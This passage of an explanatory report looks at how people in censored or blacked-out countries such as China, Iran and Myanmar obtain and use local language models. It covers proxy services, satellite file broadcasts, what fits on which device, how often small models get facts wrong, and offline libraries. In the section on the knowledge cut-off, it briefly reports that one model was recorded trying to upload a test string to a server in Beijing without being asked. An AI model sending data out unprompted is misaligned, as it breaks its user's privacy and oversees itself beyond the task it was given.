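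The leak also helped researchers find censored websites they had been missing. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million website names from the files. Because the files were not simply lists of banned sites, the team had to test each name, which they did in China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. They found 298,955 censored names that were on neither of the two lists researchers most often use.

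One of the files, about a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou, described rules for intercepting downloads of Android apps. Sheffey and colleagues think this may have helped Geedge take VPN apps apart and work out how to block them. A person who wants to run a model on a phone usually needs an app as well as the weights, so a filter could interfere with either.

### The contest with circumvention tools

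Developers of tools for reaching blocked material, such as VPNs and proxies, and the censors constantly respond to each other. Several popular tools have adopted methods for getting past Henan's filter, and Zohaib and colleagues worked with browser and tool developers to get QUIC connections past the national filter, the Great Firewall. Hoang and colleagues found that the Great Firewall's operators had fixed several faults that earlier researchers had reported.

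The most popular ready-made tools for getting around China's firewall are paid proxy services known as "airports". For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people in China who regularly bypass the firewall. Of these, 55% used an airport, and the same share used a proxy they had set up themselves. People who used only airports typically paid $2.80 a month.

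Researchers found 3,431 active "airports", which are commercial proxy services for getting around China's filters, and subscribed to 35. The user connects to a server inside China, which passes the traffic to a server abroad, reportedly over a leased private line. This avoids congestion at the border, and the airports were often faster than a direct connection to a foreign site that China does not block. They could stream video at peak hours, so they could also deliver a model file, although customers pay by the amount of data.

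The Chinese government often takes down airports, the paid proxy services that people use to get around its internet filter. It also monitors Alipay and WeChat Pay, which most airport customers pay through. Some operators censor sites themselves. Of 15 airports tested, 12 blocked sites belonging to Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, and nine blocked foreign news outlets. An operator could block a model hub in the same way, but many customers subscribe because they want foreign AI services.

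### Which model hubs and AI services are blocked

The evidence is strongest for China. Chiu (2024) used GFWeb's data to date the block on ChatGPT to 2 March 2023 and the one on huggingface.co to 7 May 2023. Users could still reach Hugging Face at times that May, and *Hugging Face Blocked!*, by the pseudonymous L-Squared, dates the lasting loss of access to 12 September at the latest. The May date therefore seems to mark the start of an intermittent block. In October 2023 Hugging Face confirmed the problem to Matsakis and said it could do little about government regulations (*Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*, 2023).

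The site then held more than 365,000 models, most of which had nothing to do with politics. L-Squared argued that the block hurt Chinese machine-learning research, which depends on such platforms. Wendzel and colleagues describe this kind of overblocking, which the Chinese government has evidently accepted. More recently, users in China have reported that they cannot reach hf.space, where Hugging Face hosts demonstrations of models. The forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China* collects these reports but contains no formal measurements.

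The evidence for Russia and Iran is thinner. Voidly (2026), a vendor of censorship data, listed 16 countries whose networks blocked Hugging Face, including China, Russia and Iran. But by late November it had paused its checks for China and Iran while it reviewed the source, and Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in Iran?* gave no verdict. Russia is hard to summarise in any case because thousands of private internet providers there each run their own filters, so a site may be blocked on one connection and open on another.

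Companies can also make their chatbots unavailable in a country. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* (2024) reports that OpenAI does not offer its services in China, Russia or Iran, so a person in Tehran might be unable to use ChatGPT even if Iran stopped filtering the internet.

People in China can also download models legally from ModelScope, a domestic hub run by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It hosts Alibaba's own Qwen models and those of other Chinese developers, and has also carried copies of some Western models, such as Meta's Llama. Downloads from ModelScope to users in China do not have to cross the border, so the national firewall does not inspect them. Alibaba can remove a model if the government objects. Regularly comparing ModelScope's catalogue with Hugging Face's would show which models China keeps out.

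Chinese models are also a decent substitute. Stanford HAI, a research institute, calls them "unavoidable" in the global market. For most people in China, the block on Hugging Face probably affects which local model they run more than whether they can run one.

### Why a single download is enough

A person who wants a local model has to get past the filter only once, and can then use the file for years or copy it for friends. She may eventually want a newer model, but even occasional downloads require getting past the filter far less often than reading a foreign newspaper every day.

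Temporary gaps in a filter are much more useful for downloading a model, which has to be done only once, than for following the news, which requires regular access. Half of the sites that Henan's filter blocked were blocked for 21 days or less during the tests, and someone who wants a model can wait that long. The national firewall has fewer such gaps, because more than half of the sites it ever blocked stayed blocked through all 256 days of testing. But a tool that gets past it for one night before the censors respond may be enough to download a model.

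The drawback is that a model is a very large file. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 12 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes (GB). Internet speeds are normally given in megabits per second. One gigabyte is 8,000 megabits, so

time in seconds = file size in gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ speed in megabits per second

At 2 megabits per second, a 6 GB file takes 6 × 8,000 ÷ 2 = 24,000 seconds, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. The student could start the download in the evening and have the model by morning. If the state throttles her connection to a tenth of that speed, the download takes almost three days:

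| Speed (megabits per second) | 6 GB model | 2-megabyte web page |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 0.2 | 66 hours 40 minutes | 80 seconds |

Throttling slows web browsing and model downloads by the same proportion, but a reader has to wait for each page, while a model can download as its user sleeps. At the lowest speed, a person who opens 30 pages a day spends 40 minutes a day waiting for them. Over 100 days, that adds up to the time needed to download the whole model.

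Interruptions can hinder a download more than low speed does. Suppose the connection fails at random about once an hour and each failure restarts the download. A download that takes 6 hours and 40 minutes then has a chance of e^−6.67, or about 1 in 800, of finishing on any one attempt. Software that resumes from where it stopped avoids most of this problem, if the website supports resuming and the user can reconnect.

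A long download is more conspicuous to the internet provider than a visit to a web page. But downloading a 6 GB model uses about as much data as two or three hours of high-definition video, and many customers of "airports", the paid proxy services people use to get around China's filters, watch Netflix.

### Whether friction still stops most people

None of this helps people who never begin the download. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, told Chiu that developers might use VPNs to get past blocks on AI sites, but the blocks still create friction for the average person. This fits Roberts's finding that few urban residents used a VPN. The airport survey cannot be used to update her figure because Habib and colleagues recruited people through channels devoted to circumvention. The human rights group HRIC (2026) reported evidence that very few people in Xinjiang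 used VPNs, though it could not tell whether the cause was effective blocking or fear.

People with a working VPN may also have less reason to want a local model. The connection that lets the student download a foreign model also lets her use ChatGPT, which is more capable than any model her laptop can run. The local model would give her some privacy and a backup if the VPN failed, but many people would probably not go to the trouble for those benefits alone.

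The friction argument is weaker when people do not have to get past the filter themselves. People who copy a model from a friend or download a Chinese model from ModelScope do not need a VPN. They still need suitable software and a reason to use it, but a national filter did not create those obstacles.

A crisis can drive up VPN use, but a government may tighten its filters at the same time. People who had not yet downloaded a model might then find their connection blocked or too slow for the download. In a shutdown like those in Iran in 2026, most people would have to rely on copies already in the country.

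## Offline distribution during internet shutdowns

Iran cut most of its roughly 90 million people off from the global internet twice in 2026, for nearly three weeks in January and for almost three months from 28 February. Local models should be most useful during such shutdowns, if people already have one or can copy one from someone nearby. The only evidence that Iranians used local models is one short report that names no user, and there is no sign that any group sent models into the country by satellite or on drives.

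### How Iran closed its internet

After protests broke out in Iran on 28 December 2025, the authorities slowed or cut connections in particular cities and districts. On 8 January they shut down almost everything. According to Filterwatch, which monitors internet censorship in Iran, Iranian networks first withdrew 98.5% of the country's addresses in IPv6, the newer addressing system, which the state's inspection equipment handles less well. Hours later the authorities cut traffic on the older system too. They also shut down text messages, phone calls and the National Information Network, a domestic network that carries Iranian banks, shops and messaging apps. IODA sends test messages to devices in each country to see whether they respond, and its measure for Iran fell to 3%.

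The communications minister put the cost of the shutdown at about 5 trillion tomans a day, and from mid-January the authorities began restoring access to approved services. Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026) describes the new system as an allowlist, a list of approved sites or users that stay connected while everything else is blocked. By late January the list included Google Search, Gmail, the main app stores, the code-sharing site GitHub and ChatGPT. Kentik, a network analysis company, estimated traffic on 27 January at about 25% of its level before the shutdown. By 12 February it had recovered to 59%.

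The second shutdown began on 28 February, shortly after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. This time the domestic network kept running. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that Iranian networks kept announcing most of their addresses to the rest of the world, although hardly any traffic flowed. The lines were mostly intact, so the state could keep them open for anyone it chose. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), published on the 59th day, reports that responses had stayed at about 3% since the start.

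Some people in Iran kept their internet access during the January shutdown. ASL19 (2026), a group that helps Iranians get around censorship, analysed 50,000 posts made that month on 48 popular Telegram news channels to see who could still publish. Even IRNA, the official news agency, lost its connection, but Filterwatch reports that outlets close to the security services, such as Fars and Tasnim, posted throughout. Officials and loyalists had "white SIM cards", which give a phone unrestricted internet access.

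The state then began to sell access as well. On 14 April it officially unveiled Internet Pro, a service for approved businesses and professions. An early version required a business licence and charged about $0.05 a gigabyte for ordinary foreign traffic and $0.25 for sites that Iran normally blocks. At the higher price, a 4-gigabyte model with 8 billion parameters would have cost $1 to download. But according to DW, Internet Pro identifies every user by national ID number and registered phone number. One engineering student who received an offer was unsure whether to accept it, and kept buying a VPN on the black market.

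Iran's government started to restore access on 26 May. Kian Vesteinsson, who wrote Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), says in Hendrix's *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (2026) that the wartime shutdown lasted 88 days and was the longest nationwide shutdown in the history of Freedom House's annual survey. The monitoring group NetBlocks had already called it a record in April, but noted that some countries had endured longer regional or intermittent shutdowns, according to Oman Observer's *Iran internet blackout is longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026). *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* calls it only the longest since Libya's outage of nearly six months during the Arab Spring.

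Internet access in Iran only partly recovered after the monthslong shutdown. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that connectivity was at 86% of its earlier level, according to NetBlocks, and traffic at about 40%, according to Kentik. Connectivity measures whether devices can connect, and traffic measures how much data they exchange. By 28 May, traffic had reached about 60%, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026).

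Filterwatch believes that the government deliberately reopened enough of the network for automatic monitors to register a recovery, but not enough for people to use it. The head of the state company that runs the international gateways said that traffic would take several days to return. Three days of figures are not enough to show which explanation is right, but Filterwatch also describes artificial delays and widespread tampering with DNS lookups, which a slow repair would not explain.

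### Getting a file through the blackout

A VPN can disguise internet traffic, but it needs a working connection. Before the wartime shutdown, up to six million people a day in Iran used Psiphon, a Canadian tool that disguises blocked traffic as other kinds. The Star's *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout*, an AFP report from about two weeks into the shutdown, puts the number at fewer than 100,000. Psiphon's data director said only the most technically skilled users were getting through.

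Iranian programmers then built their own tools, many of which exploited the allowlist. The state still permitted some Google services, so the programmers disguised other traffic as requests to Google or passed it through a shared Google Drive folder. *Iran Digital Pulse*, by digimpactlab, tracked dozens of such tools released between 28 February and 25 May. It also quotes a user who spent hours changing settings to get a connection of perhaps 100 kilobytes a second, which dropped after ten minutes. At that speed, a user could download about 60 megabytes in ten minutes and would need about 67 such sessions to download the 4-gigabyte model.

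Data also became much more expensive. The Associated Press reports that people in Tehran at times paid about $7.50 for one gigabyte, when 30 gigabytes normally cost $2.25. At the higher price, the data needed to download the same model costs $30 instead of 30 cents.

People with Starlink, the satellite internet service, could avoid Iranian networks. NetFreedom Pioneers, a nonprofit that delivers terminals to Iran, estimates that the country has roughly 50,000 of them. Some owners set up VPN servers at home and shared their connection with friends and relatives over the domestic network, which Filterwatch thinks could multiply a terminal's reach by up to 20. If every terminal served 20 people, a million people would have access, or about 1% of the population. A terminal reportedly cost up to $4,000 in early March, and owners risked arrest.

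One of those users could have downloaded a model and copied it for others. Iranians were already passing other files around by hand. In Liberties' *Anxious Observers, Trapped*, a writer in Tehran recalls that a newspaper with no internet in January asked for pages on a flash drive. Research by ASL19 and Gazzetta on the shorter shutdown of June 2025 found that 76% of respondents had helped others, such as by recommending tools or setting them up. Filterwatch infers that millions of people across the country helped, but this holds only if the respondents were typical.

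The domestic network could also help distribute models, as long as the state left it running. DeltaChat, a messaging app with servers inside Iran, kept working through the first week of the wartime shutdown. Filterwatch estimated its active accounts at about a million but could not verify the number. Users could send each other files and subscribe to channels, but moving several gigabytes is much easier with a memory stick.

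Files from strangers are risky. One Iranian downloaded a modified VPN app from a Telegram channel, and it wiped 160 gigabytes of photos and files from the phone. The software that runs a local model could carry the same kind of malware, and somebody could also alter the model's weights. A careful user with a connection can compare a file with the developer's published checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but a user who is offline has to trust whoever gave her the copy.

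### How Toosheh sends files by satellite television

Most Iranian households can receive satellite television, although it is officially banned. NetFreedom Pioneers uses it to send files through a service called Toosheh, Persian for "knapsack". *Stealth Signals Are Bypassing Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) explains how the service works. A member of the organisation wrote the article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and Telkom University reposted it.

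Staff choose the files, compress them into a bundle and put it in the format that satellite channels use to package pictures, sound and captions. They then broadcast it on a free channel from a satellite over the Middle East. The viewer plugs a USB stick into an ordinary set-top box, tunes to the channel and records the bundle like any other programme. She then moves the stick to a phone or computer, where a free app turns the recording back into files that she can copy for as many people as she likes.

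Receiving files through Toosheh leaves no trace on a network because the dish does not transmit. Viewers don't request anything, so no internet provider or website has a record of them, and the same signal reaches every roof in the region whether or not anyone records it. A Starlink terminal has to transmit, so the authorities can potentially detect its radio signal. Toosheh's users can still be identified if someone searches their home and finds the USB stick, the app or the files.

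The state can jam the satellite signal. Until 2012, Iran sometimes beamed noise at the satellite, which disabled every channel on it and brought threats of international sanctions. Iran now places antennas on high ground or tall buildings to drown out the signal in one area. This takes a lot of power and has a short range, so it cannot cover the whole country. NetFreedom Pioneers responds by sending extra data that the app can use to rebuild missing pieces. The extra data normally takes up about 5% of the bandwidth, and as much as 30% during heavy jamming.

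The number of Toosheh users is uncertain. Emilia James, the organisation's projects director, told AFP that it had about three million active users in Iran across 2025, and "thousands to hundreds of thousands" after the January shutdown. The second estimate is too wide to be of much use. The organisation can detect who is recording a broadcast no better than the government can, and it has an interest in a high figure because it depends on donors.

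Loss of funding has interrupted Toosheh more effectively than jamming has. James (2026) reports in *Quiet efforts keep information flowing during Iran's digital blackout* that the service stopped broadcasting to Iran for five months after its US State Department funding ended in August 2025. It returned 13 days into the January shutdown, after private donors covered the cost of roughly $50,000 a month. People who relied on it had no broadcasts to record during the first days of the shutdown, which were the most violent.

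Toosheh could carry a small model. Its users receive between 1 and 5 gigabytes in a package, so the 4-gigabyte model would fit in one of the larger packages, and a 6-gigabyte model would need two. Pinggy's *Best Local LLM Tools and Models in 2026* (2026) gives the size of a 27-billion-parameter model as 16 to 19 gigabytes, which would need at least four packages. Broadcasting to a million homes costs no more than broadcasting to one, but even the smallest of these models would displace most of a package's usual content at a time when people badly want news.

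NetFreedom Pioneers says that during the January shutdown it sent news reports, official statements, first-aid tutorials for medics and injured protesters, guides to using Starlink safely, and software for evading censorship and surveillance. Its description does not mention language models.

A second satellite service could not realistically carry a language model. Its channel shows a series of QR codes on the television screen, and an app reads them through the phone's camera while the phone stays offline. The operator digitally signs every broadcast so that the app can reject fakes. This is enough for news articles and VPN settings, but a QR code holds at most about 3 kilobytes, so a 4-gigabyte model would need more than 1.3 million of them.

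### What is known about local models in the blackout

*Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives*, a short article on the technology news site AI-Radar, describes two local models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, as a valuable resource during Iran's January shutdown. It does not say who ran them or how many people did, and it cites no source, so readers cannot trace the claim to a first-hand account.

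Some of the details are plausible. AI-Radar wrote that the shutdown had lasted more than 400 hours, a point it would have reached about 25 January, and that people could open only a few sites, including Google, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Filterwatch's allowlist from that week also includes Google and ChatGPT, but not DeepSeek. At 4 bits per weight, the two models would fit on many home computers. The exact model names and sizes suggest that the story began with somebody's own setup, perhaps in a forum post, but this is a guess.

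A few genuine accounts would confirm that a downloaded model works without the internet, which nobody doubts. They would not show that many Iranians had one, because the people who can post about their experience during a blackout are unusually skilled or well connected. The lack of reports does not prove that local models were rare either, since someone who was completely offline could not have posted about having one.

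Demand for local models may also have been lower than expected because ChatGPT was on the allowlist in late January. OpenAI's refusal to serve Iran may still have kept some people from using it, and AI-Radar found the chatbot uncooperative about getting around censorship. When a government allows a hosted chatbot during a shutdown, people have an easy substitute for a local model, but the government can switch it off.

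Activist groups have started to teach people how to run models locally. In an HRF video, the group's technical lead shows Win Ko Ko Aung, an exiled activist from Myanmar, how to run a model on his own computer with Ollama, a free program. One reason given in the video is that he could keep using the model if a regime restricted the internet. The training is for people who can download a model before a shutdown, and it does not get one to anyone already cut off.

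### What a model adds to older offline libraries

People have distributed large amounts of digital material without the internet before. In Cuba, distributors compile a weekly package of about a terabyte of television, films, music, apps and magazines, and sell copies from hard drives across the island. A 4-gigabyte language model would take up about 0.4% of the package. Press estimates of its audience have run into the millions, though none is precise. The distributors generally leave out politics, which probably helps explain why the government has tolerated them.

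North Korea is much less tolerant. Activists, with support from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), have smuggled in USB sticks carrying foreign films and other material. Most evidence of how widely foreign media spreads there comes from people who have left. In *A Quiet Opening* (2012), Kretchun and Kim found that nearly half of a sample of refugees and travellers had watched foreign DVDs inside the country. People who leave are probably more interested in the outside world than those who stay, so the share of the whole population may well have been lower.

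Offline Wikipedia is the closest equivalent to a local model. Kiwix, a free program, lets people store the whole encyclopedia on a phone or computer, and schools and prisons without internet access use it. The English edition with pictures takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, 25 times as much as the small model. As with Toosheh, nobody can fully count the people who read copies passed from hand to hand.

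The model is smaller because it does not store the articles, and it makes mistakes that an encyclopedia would not, but it can answer questions. A person with a first-aid manual has to find the right page and work out whether it applies to the wound in front of her. With a model, she can describe the wound and ask what to do next, or ask about a term she does not know. The model can also translate, so an Iranian who reads only Persian could use it to read an English article from a Toosheh package. For that kind of task, it works from the text it is given and depends less on what it learned in training.

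Locally run models and offline libraries do not contain the day's news. People in Tehran could not have used a model trained in 2025 to find out which districts the air strikes had hit that morning. Toosheh and Radio Zamaneh could both send daily bulletins. Radio Zamaneh, an Amsterdam broadcaster, began a nightly shortwave programme in Persian during the January protests.

In a survey that the Iranian president's office published in May, 47.5% of respondents said the restrictions had harmed their business or income, 36.1% mentioned disruption to their education, 31.9% reduced access to world news, and 30.7% difficulty contacting family and friends. A local model could have helped a student revise for an exam or a shopkeeper write an advertisement, but it could not have sent the advertisement to customers abroad or connected a mother in Tehran with her sons overseas.

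## What a model on a laptop or phone can and cannot tell its user

A person who runs a good small model in late 2026 can use it to learn about a famous event, work through a science problem or translate an article. She is much less likely to get a correct answer about an obscure person, date or law, and she cannot get one about anything that happened after the developer collected the training text. In such cases small models often make up an answer that reads just like a correct one.

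### What fits on which device

The weights have to fit in a device's working memory, with room left for the operating system and the conversation. Google publishes estimates for its open-weight family, Gemma 4, which make up the first three rows here:

| Device | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 2 or 4 billion | 1.1 to 2.5 GB |
| Laptop with 16 GB of memory | 12 billion | 6.7 GB |
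| Desktop with a 24 GB graphics card | 31 billion | 17.5 GB |
| Server | about 1 trillion | 233 GB or more |

The laptop and desktop figures assume 4 bits per weight, while the phone versions store some weights at 2 bits. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the phone models also run offline on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The last row is Mistral Large 4, whose smallest version is 233 gigabytes according to Bartlett (2026) in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*. For hardware between a desktop and a server, Ganglani (2026) writes in *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* that a model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

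*The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, and high-end gaming laptops have 32. New laptops designed for local AI have up to 128 gigabytes and cost up to $6,000. A top gaming graphics card cost just under $2,500 in August 2025, not including the rest of the computer.

Ackerman was writing for American buyers. Comparable figures for China, Iran or Myanmar are hard to find, but old and cheap devices are presumably more common in poorer countries. Many people there could run only a model small enough for a phone or for a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

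A computer can run a model larger than its memory. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model in 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly. The user would still have to store the file and spend a week downloading it at 20 megabits per second.

### How far small models lag behind the best

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, measured in October.

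Most of those models need a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one top gaming graphics card lag 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. It had not replaced that estimate by late November 2026. It warned that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Models that run on an ordinary laptop are further behind, because a laptop cannot run the larger models in Epoch AI's comparison.

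In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on such a card, scored 52 on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Willison 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Two much larger Chinese models, with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, scored one point higher.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the same model a 20. IBM's Granite 4.2 8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, scores 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 8B*. Someone with a 16-gigabyte laptop therefore gets a much weaker model than someone with a gaming desktop.

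Desktop users, at least, can avoid the political refusals of Chinese models without settling for a much less capable model. Qwen4 35B A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, lead the ranking of models with 4 to 40 billion parameters in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

### Why rare facts disappear first

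A model learns grammar from every sentence in its training data, and a vast number of documents repeat that Paris is the capital of France. The name of the judge in a provincial trial in 1994 may appear in only three. Each appearance changes the model's weights slightly, and training on other text can then undo much of that change.

A small model has fewer weights than a large one, so each weight has to serve more purposes and the model can't keep as many rare facts distinct. Training favours whatever improves the most predictions, so a small model learns grammar and famous facts but mixes up obscure ones.

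The small model can still write a sentence that names a judge. Its training text contained many sentences in which a name followed "the judge was", so it gives names as a group a high probability there, even if no single name is much more likely than the others. The program then picks one. The reader cannot tell from the wording whether that name had a probability of 96% or 6%.

### What tests of recall have found

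Artificial Analysis tests factual recall with AA-Omniscience, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores nothing if it declines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose this scoring to test both how much models can recall and whether they abstain when they don't know the answer. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy.

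On the revised test, the hosted model Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Qwen3.8 27B answers 17.3% of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gives a wrong answer about 29% of the time and otherwise declines or answers only in part. For every 100 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
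|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 17 | 24 | 59 |

More than half of the smaller model's definite answers are wrong, compared with about one in eight of Claude's. The questions are deliberately hard and mostly concern professional subjects, so these are not error rates for ordinary conversation. But they suggest that people should not rely on a desktop model for an obscure name or number.

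The same Qwen model does well on questions that depend more on reasoning. It scores 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions on which experts with doctorates average 65%.

Size also matters among models from the same developer. On the earlier version of the recall test, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a net score of −42 to the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters and −30 to the one with 397 billion. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored −10, although the smaller Qwen model was in the same range as GPT-5 on general ability.

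Large models also do better in a test on a narrower subject. Bingenheimer, a scholar of Buddhism, asks open-weight models multiple-choice questions about Buddhist history. Each question has four options, so a model could get 25% right by guessing. The best models he runs in the cloud get more than 90% right. Among those he runs locally, two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters do best.

Developers can make a model invent fewer answers even when they cannot add to its knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough for a phone, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the recall test. When it fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer only 8% of the time. It is also one of the most capable models of its size in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. A person who cannot check answers may be safer with a model that often declines than with a more knowledgeable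 one that guesses.

### Languages other than English

Small models fall further behind larger ones on a multilingual exam than their fluency might suggest. *Gemma 4*, an online reference page, lists scores of 88.4% for Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model, 76.6% for the larger phone model and 67.4% for the smaller one.

The exam covers 14 languages, including Chinese and Arabic but not Persian, Burmese, Uyghur or Tibetan. Good evidence about small models in those four languages is lacking, and a high average score in other languages does not guarantee that a model on a phone can write a usable sentence in Uyghur.

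Persian probably fares best of the four, since Iranians at home and abroad write a great deal online. Far less text exists in Uyghur and Tibetan, so a fact that appears often in English text may appear rarely in theirs. The Chinese state also controls what people inside China can publish in both languages, so the training data is more likely to be biased.

Waight and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and English answers suggests that a user who reads English can avoid some of this by asking in English. She could also ask the model to translate its English answer, but a model that writes Tibetan badly will also translate badly into it.

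### The knowledge cut-off

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, and the developer stops collecting text some time before that. The date of the latest text is the model's *knowledge cut-off*. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B on 14 August 2026, so the original file contains no news of anything later. The model may be able to describe the 1989 crackdown, which people have written about for decades, but not this morning's arrests. It will probably also describe the last few months before the cut-off poorly, because people had written less about them by then.

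If a user asks who governs a province, the model may name last year's governor as the current one, and she may not notice the mistake.

This limits the threat that local models pose to censors, who focus on events still unfolding, such as those behind the bursts of posts that King, Pan and Roberts studied.

A user with an internet connection can add a web search tool but loses some of the privacy of working offline. Bartlett explains that a model cannot open a connection by itself, but a tool that acts on its output can reach whatever the computer can reach. He reports that the AI company Cohere recorded another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, trying to upload a test string to a server in Beijing without being asked. This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and Cohere could not tell whether it was deliberate or a leftover from training.

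### Adding an offline library

*Retrieval* lets a model answer from documents as well as from its weights. When the user asks a question, a program searches a library on her device and copies the most relevant passages into the model's input. The library can be newer than the model and can contain facts the model never learned.

Small models are often better at using a text than at recalling a fact. Qwen3.8 27B scores 82% on a test of finding and combining information in long documents, compared with 17.3% on the recall test, though the comparison is rough because the questions are different. The model does much worse on some harder document tests, scoring 22.8% on one that uses long, fragmented medical records.

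*Survival LLM*, a free program for emergencies, combines a local model with about 930,000 Wikipedia articles, medical references and official safety guides. The full library is a 9-gigabyte download and takes up 19 gigabytes once installed. The program selects a model that fits the computer's memory and shows the user the articles used for each answer.

The developer tested four models on 22 questions about blackouts and first aid, and counted an answer as right if it got the main point of official guidance right:

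| Model | Download | Right answers out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 80 GB | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18 GB | 21 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25 GB | 19 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 6 GB | 14 |

The 8-billion-parameter model, the one most laptop owners could run, missed eight questions even with a library to work from, so a library evidently does not make up for a weak model.

With only 22 questions, the figures are imprecise. Fourteen right answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 80%, and the difference between 19 and 21 could easily be chance. The models also come from different companies, so size may not explain the whole gap. The developer graded the answers blind but also wrote the program. The test used an earlier version of the library, and the developer did not report how the models did without the library. None of the questions was about politics.

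Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet*, by a teacher of emergency management, recommends carrying an offline model on a flash drive. In its example, a user asks how to purify water with charcoal, sand and a plastic bottle, and the model gives a clear plan within seconds. The article does not test whether such plans are correct. A homemade filter like this can make water look clean without killing all the germs, so a plan that left out boiling could make someone ill.

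A laptop also needs power. Survival LLM's developer measured a power draw of about 100 watts on a MacBook Pro while the model was answering, and estimates that a full battery lasts for 100 to 300 questions.

### One question with and without a library

Suppose police in China detain a classmate of our student, and she asks a small model how long they can hold him before prosecutors must decide whether to approve his arrest. Under China's criminal procedure law, the police normally have three days to ask for approval and can extend this by up to four days. They can take up to 30 days if they suspect him of committing crimes repeatedly, in several places or with a gang. Prosecutors then have seven days to decide, so the longest total is 37 days.

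Without a library, the model has to produce the number from its weights. It might give "15 days" a probability of 35%, "37 days" 25%, "30 days" 15%, and other numbers the rest. The most likely answer would be wrong. Fifteen days is the usual maximum for a different punishment, administrative detention for minor offences, which often appears in similar text. The model may also cite an article of the law by number, which it could invent too, and the answer would not warn her that these details were false.

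With a library that contains the law, the process has four steps, and errors can enter at each:

1. The program searches for passages that resemble her question. It may find the rule on administrative detention instead, or an older version of the right law.
2. It copies the passages into the model's input. If it cuts one short, the 30-day exception may be missing.
3. The model writes an answer. It may misread the exception, or add something from its weights that is not in the passage, such as an invented right to a phone call.
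4. The student opens the passage and compares it with the answer. This catches most inventions from the third step, but only if she takes the trouble, can follow legal language and has the right passage in front of her.

She would probably have to add the law herself, since an American emergency library is unlikely to include it. Survival LLM can search PDFs and other files its user adds, so she could also add banned books or reports a friend has given her.

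Even a correct answer to her question might mislead her, because Chinese police can also hold some suspects for up to six months in what the law calls residential surveillance at a designated location, and a search for the time limit on arrests might not find that rule. She also could not learn from the model or the library where her classmate is.

### Whether an unreliable answer is better than state media

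The mistakes matter more because users of local models in censored countries often can't easily check what the model tells them. A person who believes a false legal deadline may wait too long to find a lawyer. On this view, an uncensored model that makes things up is no more trustworthy than a censored one, and may be worse if people believe it because it is uncensored.

People often defend small models, despite their errors, by pointing out that the alternative is often state media. This is a good argument about well-documented political events. A student who has only seen the official version of 1989 learns something important if a model tells her that soldiers shot civilians in Beijing, even if it gives the wrong street name. Many documents describe the shootings, so a small model is much more likely to get them right than a detail that appears in only a few.

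The case for using a local model is weaker for medical and practical questions. Governments have little reason to lie about treating burns, and a printed first-aid manual is more reliable than an 8-billion-parameter model. People with enough storage space can also use an offline encyclopedia instead of state media or a model.

The two kinds of error also differ in how easily people can detect them. State media outlets repeat the same false account, so reading a second newspaper does not help. A model's inventions tend to vary between attempts. If the student asks about the detention limit five times and gets 15, 37, 30, 15 and 7 days, she has good reason to distrust all of them. Getting the same answer five times is weaker evidence that the model is right than varying answers are that it is wrong, because the model may have learned a common mistake. A second developer's model may have learned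 the same mistake from the same websites.

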